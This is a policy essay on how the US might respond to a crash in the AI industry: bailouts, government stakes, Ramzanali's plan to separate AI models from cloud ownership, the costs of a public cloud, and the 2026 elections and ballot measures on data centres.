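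The security case for a rescue is that the United States must not lose its leading AI companies while it competes with China, or the cloud systems its agencies depend on. But bankruptcy doesn't necessarily close a company. An American court can let it keep operating while it renegotiates its debts, and the government can block a sale to a foreign buyer. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in November 2025 that the country had at least five major AI developers and that others would replace any that failed.

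Promising help in advance would also encourage companies to take more risk. Suppose a neocloud would pay 15 percent interest on a $1 billion loan, but only 5 percent if the government guaranteed it. The guarantee would save the neocloud $100 million a year even without a crash, and would make it easier to build data centres that nobody needed.

### From a backstop to a stake

OpenAI's chief financial officer raised the idea of such a guarantee in November 2025, when she said she hoped the federal government might back the financing of chips and data centres. OpenAI's leaders retreated from the remark, and the White House disavowed it. Ramzanali points to a similar suggestion in a J.P. Morgan analysis of how the industry might raise $5 trillion over five years. After counting cash, shares and several kinds of debt, the bank still found a $1.4 trillion gap, and it suggested governments as one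 possible source of the money.

Governments already support the industry in other ways. An executive order from President Trump encourages federal agencies to offer loans, guarantees and tax incentives to data centre projects. About 40 states offer subsidies. In Missouri, a project that invests $25 million and creates ten jobs can avoid all state and local sales taxes.

In 2026 the discussion turned to public ownership. In June, Trump said that making AI companies partners with the public "would be a beautiful thing". Lichtenberg (2026) compared his position with that of the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. A month later, Deutscher (2026) wrote that OpenAI could reportedly give the US government a 5% stake, which is one form such a partnership might take.

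A stake would give the government a reason to protect the company, even if it cost taxpayers nothing. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the government's 5 percent would be worth $50 billion, and any rule that halved OpenAI's value would cost the government $25 billion on paper. Some conservatives object for a different reason. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, argues that such stakes would concentrate more power in Washington.

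In September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, refused to absolve AI companies of responsibility for harm their products cause, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). His refusal was about legal liability, so it doesn't rule out a financial rescue.

### Ramzanali's plan

Ramzanali thinks Congress should debate its response before a crash, because it wrote the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis, in a hurry. The largest US banks are now bigger than they were before that crisis.

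He would not bail out AI companies. If Congress helped any firm anyway, he would demand something for the public in return, such as shares. He would ban circular financing if it was a direct cause of the crash. He would also make companies disclose how they finance data centres and stop them from keeping the debt out of their accounts. Meta, for example, is getting a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana through a special-purpose vehicle whose debt is not on Meta's balance sheet.

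For workers, Ramzanali proposes larger and longer unemployment payments that also cover gig workers, as Congress provided during the Covid-19 pandemic. He would remove work requirements from programmes such as food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. States can seek waivers from some of these rules where local unemployment is high, but AI might put translators out of work nationwide without making any one county's rate unusual. He also proposes a digital version of the Works Progress Administration, the 1930s agency that gave jobs to millions of unemployed people. It would match laid-off programmers and designers with governments that need them. The original agency's first budget was 6.7 percent of GDP, equivalent to about $2 trillion in today's economy.

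The most radical part of the plan would separate ownership of AI models from ownership of the machines that run them. Ramzanali's precedent is the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which made banks choose between taking deposits and dealing in securities. Under his plan, Amazon's cloud business would become a separate company from its retail business, Alphabet would sell Google Cloud, and Nvidia would sell its stakes in AI developers. Developers could still rent computing power. A new agency would oversee utility-style rules, such as requiring cloud companies and model developers to treat customers fairly and let their products work with competitors'.

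A split would make it harder for one company to use profits from its shop or search engine to buy both failed data centres and failed AI developers. Anthropic's experience of renting most of its computing also suggests that a developer can succeed without owning a cloud company. But dividing the original company's obligations would be difficult. Google's suppliers, for example, would want to know which new company would honour its purchase commitments.

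The split could also weaken open-weight models, because Ramzanali's rule would stop Amazon, Nvidia and any other company that owned data centres or designed chips from developing models. Unless someone else paid for open models, Anthropic and OpenAI would face less price competition.

### The cost of a public cloud

Ramzanali proposes that the government buy stranded data centres and turn them into a public cloud. The buyers could include the national laboratories. They already run computers for the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing.

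Running and eventually replacing the chips would be harder for a government than buying them. If it acquired a site with 100,000 H100s and ran them all the time, electricity would cost about $123 million a year, at about 14 cents an hour for each chip. If new chips cost $30,000 each and did four times as much work, 25,000 of them would provide the same computing for $750 million. The government would have to set aside another $150 million a year for five years to buy them.

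That comes to $273 million a year before staff and repairs. In 2023, the task force that designed the research resource proposed a budget of $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year. One second-hand data centre could therefore use up most of the annual budget.

Scherer, like Kshirsagar, thinks AI chips will be obsolete within a few years. Even if they last longer, as rents for older chips suggest, a government could lose much of their value by acting slowly. If Congress took two years to approve a purchase, a two-year-old chip would be four years old when the public cloud opened. Congress could reduce this problem by authorising purchases in advance or by buying mainly buildings and power connections.

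A public cloud for researchers would be useful, especially if companies cut their own research in a bust, as Ramzanali expects. But it wouldn't compete with Amazon for commercial customers such as banks. To hold down commercial prices, the government would have to serve many ordinary companies and keep buying new chips at roughly the hyperscalers' scale. Without that commitment, a public cloud would mainly change who does AI research and have less effect on who controls the industry.

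### Politics after financial crises

Reforms on this scale need large, stable majorities, which financial crises tend to weaken. In *Going to Extremes* (2016), the economists Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied more than 800 general elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, governing majorities shrank, and far-right parties increased their share of the vote by an average of 30 percent (for example, from 10 percent of the vote to 13 percent). Far-left parties made no comparable gains. The effects were strongest in the first five years and had mostly faded after ten.

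Funke and colleagues found no similar pattern after ordinary recessions. If that holds for an AI crash, a slump confined to technology companies would be much less politically dangerous than a crash that brought down banks. The American electoral system makes it hard for new parties to succeed, so a shift to the far right would probably happen within the Republican Party.

An average also does not show how differently countries can respond to the same crash. After 1929, American voters elected Franklin Roosevelt, who expanded public employment and regulated the banks. In Germany, the Nazis' share of the vote rose from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 37.3 percent in July 1932.

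Doctorow has warned that governments might respond to an AI crash with austerity, meaning cuts to public spending. That could be dangerous. Germany's government cut spending and raised taxes during the Depression, and a 2021 study by Galofré-Vilà and colleagues found that the Nazis gained more votes where austerity hit harder. In the United States, some austerity would be almost automatic, because nearly all states have to balance their budgets and would lose tax revenue in a crash. The federal government could borrow to make up for this. Unemployment benefits cost $120 billion a month at the peak of the pandemic. A year at that rate would cost $1.44 trillion, and borrowing that much at today's yield of about 5 percent would cost $72 billion a year in interest.

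The response to a crash can also take years or disappoint the people who demanded it. After the crash of 1873, Democrats won the House in 1874 for the first time since before the Civil War, but Congress didn't regulate the railroads until 1887. Congress reformed banking within two years of the 2008 crash, but many voters thought the government had saved the banks and abandoned homeowners, and Democrats lost 63 House seats in 2010.

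*An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that Democrats could build a lasting majority by refusing to rescue the AI industry. The 2010 midterm results give this argument some support, but unemployment was above 9 percent at the time, which would have hurt any governing party. Voters might also punish a party whose refusal to help made a recession worse. Blakeley agrees that investors should bear the losses, but that alone wouldn't prevent the concentration of ownership she fears, because a bank that loses money on a data centre can still sell it to Microsoft.

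### The elections of November 2026

Voters have begun to restrict the industry before any crash. On 3 November 2026, they favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed development, including five complete bans, and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota.

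These places don't represent the whole country, since a data centre is more likely to reach the ballot where people are already arguing about one. But the opposition extends beyond them. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in which 71 percent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres. People worry about electricity and water supplies, noise and land use.

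The bans could have mixed effects on ownership. If companies build fewer data centres before a bust, they will leave fewer stranded assets and unpaid loans. But a ban on new sites makes existing ones more valuable, and hyperscalers own many of those. Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in US capacity. Fear of such limits contributed to the fall in technology shares on 5 November, which Stanciuc (2026) described in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*.

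Democrats won control of Congress in the same elections, though commentators disagree about how much AI contributed. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes more of the result to voters' anxiety about technology. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent said AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote, but people can name many major factors, and the answers don't show whether AI changed anyone's choice.

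*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a super PAC network partly funded by OpenAI's president and investors at a16z, lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Super PACs are campaign groups that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million by the network and its allies. Much of that $44.4 million also came from the industry, since Anthropic gave $40 million to one of the organisations behind these groups. Most of the candidates opposed by the groups that want stricter rules were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats, so the results are weak evidence of what the money achieved.

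Some reports overstate the industry's defeat. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), for example, combines AI groups with cryptocurrency groups, which spent more than $64 million on Ohio's Senate race alone. Money may also matter more in primaries, where fewer people vote. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the two largest AI networks spent $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York, lost.

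### What the new Congress could pass

Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong AI law in early 2027, with safety standards and mandatory testing for the most powerful models. On the morning after the election, he thought Democrats might have 56 Senate seats. They would then need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and 11 to override a presidential veto. Trahan (2026), who represents Massachusetts in the House, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that her party can't wait until the 2028 election to act. But in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the party to divide because its new members won in very different places and agree on little about AI.

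The campaign over bailouts is more relevant to ownership than safety testing, which would not determine who bought a bankrupt data centre. On 20 November the Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urged Democrats to rule out using public money to rescue the industry under any circumstances. The People United's *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires* asks voters to demand a similar pledge from their representatives. Such a pledge would need careful wording, or opponents could use it against Ramzanali's public cloud, which would also spend public money on the industry's failed projects.

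A Democratic Congress could probably block a large new rescue fund. Dodd-Frank also stops the Federal Reserve from using its emergency lending powers to save a single company. Congress would find it harder to stop a covert bailout, because the administration could approve a takeover or sign a generous government contract without a new law, so the largest companies could gain from a crash even if every member of Congress had promised not to rescue them.

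### Campaigning while the industry is weak

Some opponents of the industry see a crash as an opportunity. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, an online essay apparently from spring 2025, argues that a crash would leave AI companies short of money and less able to resist restrictions, and that journalists and the public would turn against them. It urges campaigners to build alliances beyond the AI safety community before a crash. It argues that waiting for an AI disaster instead would be riskier, because models capable of causing one would already be hard to control.

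Several readers of the essay disagreed. One thought richer companies would absorb the failed ones, people would keep using AI, and most of the anger would come from investors. Another pointed out that AI developers can quickly cut spending on research and training, whereas cloud companies can't reverse their spending on data centres they have already built. An oversupply of computing would also lower developers' cost of serving customers. The author accepted that point but worried that researchers with cheap chips and less pressure to release products might invent more efficient kinds of AI.

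The essay's account of AI companies' finances is out of date. It described both OpenAI and Anthropic as losing more than $5 billion a year, but Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. The November votes also weaken its claim that a crash is the best time to campaign, since opponents of data centres won almost everywhere while companies were still building them. After a crash, a town with high unemployment might welcome the construction jobs.

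A crash could still help campaigners who want to change who owns data centres rather than stop their construction. A proposal to buy them has little chance while their owners can sell at a profit. It would become more realistic once lenders were looking for a buyer, but campaigners would have to compete with hyperscalers that could make an offer within a week.
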